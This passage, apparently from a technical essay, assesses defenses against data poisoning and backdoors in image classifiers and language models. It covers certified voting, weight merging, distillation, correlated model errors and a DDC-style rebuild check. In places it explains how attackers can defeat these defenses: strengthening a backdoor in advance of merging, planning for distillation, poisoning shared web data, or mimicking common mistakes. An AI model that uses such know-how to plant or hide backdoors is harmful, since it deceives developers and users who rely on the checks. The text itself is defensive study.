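Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Suppose seven of nine classifiers label a road sign as a stop sign and two label it as a speed limit. The certificate is 2. Two poisoned examples can switch at most two votes, which leaves a majority of five to four for the stop sign. A third poisoned example could reverse the result. Changing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different group.

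The guarantee requires deterministic training, since chance could otherwise change votes in groups that the attacker never touched. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each group and fix the random seeds. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also protects against backdoors with triggers, if the trigger doesn't affect models trained on clean data. If the vote on a stickered stop sign has a large enough certificate, the attacker's poisoned examples cannot have changed it.

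Accuracy falls because each classifier sees only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images still had a correct label and a sufficient certificate.

| Images | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
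| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The results for digits are impressive, but digits are easy to learn from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the vote withstood only nine changes among 50,000 training images. Its accuracy was about 70%, while a single good network trained on all the images exceeds 90%. Training all 50 classifiers took only about 75 minutes on one GPU, but the user has to run all 50 to label a picture.

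The method works much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every classifier can then learn from all the images and ignore the labels outside its own group. With 1,000 groups, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. It would not protect against the BadNets attack on traffic signs, because the attackers added new images with stickers.

Better voting schemes may not improve the guarantee much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to do a task well, a training set of N examples can withstand at most a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, Levine and Feizi's method is within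 a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

The same arithmetic looks discouraging for language models. With k groups, the largest possible certificate is k/2, so withstanding the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take at least 500 groups, even with a unanimous vote. Their largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 groups, that would leave 520 million tokens each, enough at their usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight for a model with 26 million weights, 1/500 the size of the original. It's also unclear how 500 models would vote on an essay. Adding groups would not protect against tampered training code or a malicious architecture that all the models shared.

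### Merging the weights

Merging means averaging the weights of two or more models, so that the user has to run only one. It fails for independently trained models because their neurons do not match up. Take two small networks, each with two neurons, that both calculate φ(x₁) − φ(x₂):

```
network A:  neuron 1 reads x1, neuron 2 reads x2, answer = neuron 1 − neuron 2
network B:  neuron 1 reads x2, neuron 2 reads x1, answer = neuron 2 − neuron 1
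```

The networks behave identically, but their neurons are in the opposite order. In the averaged network, both neurons receive half of x₁ plus half of x₂, and both output weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. A defender could try to put the neurons of two real networks in the same order before averaging them, but independently trained networks may not have neurons that correspond so closely.

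Averaging makes more sense for models that developers have fine-tuned from a common ancestor. If one of four such models contains a backdoor that changed its weights by Δ, the average contains only Δ/4, which may be too weak to work. Averaging also weakens any useful skill that only one model learned. An attacker who expects merging can make the backdoor stronger in advance, as Gu and colleagues did with their traffic-sign network. And a backdoor in the common ancestor is in all four models, so averaging leaves it at full strength. Merging might therefore protect a developer against one dishonest supplier of fine-tuned models, but it requires the models to share an origin, which an independent check should avoid.

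### Distilling the suspect into a fresh student

A defender could also train a new model on the suspect model's answers and then discard the suspect. The new model would not reuse any of the suspect's weights, and if the prompts did not contain the trigger, its training data would include no examples of the backdoor's behavior. Many conventional backdoors would probably not transfer to the new model, because they hardly affect ordinary answers.

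However, the Virus Infection Attack shows that an attacker who expects distillation can plan for it. Subliminal learning could also pass on a trait unnoticed. The defender should at least give the student starting weights unrelated to the teacher's, which makes subliminal transfer much weaker.

Some common ways of reducing the data or storage needed for distillation do not make it safer. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, with student and teacher based on the same small model. Training on a few hundred different texts, each used several times, transferred about 90% as much of the teacher's preference as training on 20,000 texts. To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. This can increase the transfer, and the effect was strongest when the researchers kept between 5 and 30 tokens.

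Distilling the suspect model into a randomly initialized student takes a full training run, and the student may still be less capable than the suspect. Starting from an existing pretrained model takes much less compute, but the defender then has to trust that model. In either case, there is no test to show that the backdoor is gone.

### Why keep the suspect?

DDC can check a fast, modern compiler using a trusted compiler that is slow and limited. A second model, however, needs to be about as good as the suspect, or the suspect's better answers will look like deviations. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) when they used one language model's answers to grade other models. Each judge underrated models that were more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones.

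But if a clean model of equal quality exists, the simplest solution is to use it and delete the suspect model. Running both adds nothing if the user resolves every disagreement in favour of the clean model, because the final answer is then always the clean model's.

Wheeler's argument against relying on the trusted compiler alone partly applies to models. If nobody can be sure the second model is clean, keeping both models forces an attacker to corrupt both. The user then has to stop and investigate whenever the models disagree, as on the Swedish railway. This could be worthwhile for a few very important decisions.

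A small trusted model could still do the narrower job of checking code written by a stronger suspect model for known kinds of flaws, as an ordinary code-analysis tool does. It would not need to match the suspect model's ability, because noticing that a program skips its certificate checks, for example, is easier than writing the program.

### Do separately made programs fail independently?

Any scheme with two models assumes that they won't both fail in the same way. Software engineers tested this assumption for N-version programming, in which several teams write their own versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs, written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and the researchers accepted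 it only after it passed 200 tests.

The researchers then ran a million further tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points are in a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

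Wheeler argues that this result does not undermine DDC, because the students made honest mistakes, whereas a self-copying backdoor is very unlikely to appear twice by accident. Shared failures also have far more chances to appear in a million tests than in the single compilation that DDC checks. Comparing two models gives only part of this protection. A planted backdoor is unlikely to appear by chance in an independent model, but the comparison has to cover a vast range of inputs, on which honest mistakes are common.

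*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, using the same specification and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the first 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed afterwards | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
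| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The shared failures persisted when the language or the agent changed. The researchers could compare 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

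Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, more than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Voting is less effective against a mistake that many programs share.

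Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models therefore worked better than asking one model repeatedly, but their failures were still far from independent.

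### Shared errors among language models

Language models also make the same mistakes outside programming. Kim and colleagues found that when two models from a set of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

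In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A buyer who used them as independent checks on each other might in effect have been using one model twice.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models may well be no more independent, because accuracy and shared errors tend to rise together.

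When models make the same mistakes, a vote can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

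Such shared mistakes partly help in finding backdoors. Clean models that make the same mistakes disagree less often, so a disagreement caused by a backdoor is easier to notice. But comparing the models can miss a backdoor that imitates a common mistake. For example, if a trigger makes the suspect model skip a certificate check and the second model skips it by mistake, the two will agree.

### Causes that can reach both models

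These figures measure honest mistakes. An attack that put the same backdoor into both models would be more serious. Developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, so documents that an attacker publishes there may enter the training data of competing companies. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a single set of documents could plant the same trigger in two otherwise unconnected models, even if their sizes differed greatly. Both would then respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor.

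Shared software is another common cause. If two teams use the same training framework, a tampered loss calculation in it could add the same backdoor to both models, even if their training data didn't overlap. Writing their main programs separately doesn't help much if both teams download the same libraries.

Developers also train models on one another's outputs, either deliberately through distillation or because text written by models is now common on the web. This could spread a visible payload from one company's model to another's. A hidden preference could spread too, especially if both companies started from the same open-weight model. Developers can even use the same tools to select training data, such as the classifier that chose web pages for Open-1B.

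Using a different company's model is therefore not enough. A defender would want to know where both models' data, software and starting weights came from, but few companies publish this in full. Experiments can't easily replace this information. Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates that matter for safety, and tests are unlikely to set off a backdoor with a rare trigger.

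### A two-stage check for a model with a parent

DDC was designed for a compiler that an earlier compiler had built. The corresponding case here is a child model whose training data came from a parent model. Suppose someone edits the parent's finished weights to give it a hidden preference. The parent then writes training data, and the child picks up the preference from them. An exact replay of the child's training would find nothing wrong, because the stored data already carry the preference. A check modelled on DDC would go back one generation further:

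```
stage 1:  rebuild the parent from its recipe, with no untrusted model involved
stage 2:  have the rebuilt parent write the data again, and train a new child on them
compare the new child with the suspect child
```

The argument for using an independently trained model as the second compiler is by analogy, and no experiment supports it. How well the method would work depends mainly on how closely the developers can repeat each step.

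In the best case, the testers can replay everything bit for bit, including the random choices the parent made when it wrote the data. The rebuilt parent will then lack the edit. If the edit changed even one token of the stored data, the new data will be different, and the testers will notice before they train a new child. If the old and new data are identical, the edit cannot have reached the child through them. The testers can then replay the child's training to check whether its weights match those data. This would be a real counterpart to DDC, and the testers would not need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. But like any exact replay, it would miss poisoned documents in the parent's declared data, and a second training stack, not an independently trained model, would play the second compiler.

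If the testers instead train an independent parent, with new seeds or new data, the assumptions behind DDC fail one after another.

| Step | What DDC assumes | Why it fails for models |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the parent | The trusted compiler translates the parent's source code accurately | The training data do not fix what the parent should do, so there is no exact standard of accuracy |
| Write the data again | The parent gives the same output whichever compiler built it | Two honest parents write different answers to the same prompts |
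| Train the new child | The rebuilt parent translates the child's source code accurately | The child's data do not fix all of its behaviour, and the data have already changed |
| Compare | Honest results are identical | Two honest children differ in both weights and behaviour |

Using the same random numbers to generate the text would not make the second step work. The two parents assign slightly different probabilities to each token, so sooner or later they will produce different tokens, and their text will diverge from then on.

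The testers could still look for a particular behaviour that worries them, such as favouring a certain politician. They could rebuild the parent and the child 19 times with different seeds and measure the behaviour in every child. If nobody had tampered with the suspect and it was made in the same way, it would show the behaviour more strongly than all 19 rebuilt children only one time in twenty. A suspect far outside their range would deserve a closer look. This would cost 19 times as much as training both models once, and it would work only if the testers chose the right behaviour and used prompts that bring it out, so it would miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

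But even one successful rebuild would give the developers a child that could not have inherited anything from the edited parent. If the child performed as well as the suspect, they could release it instead.
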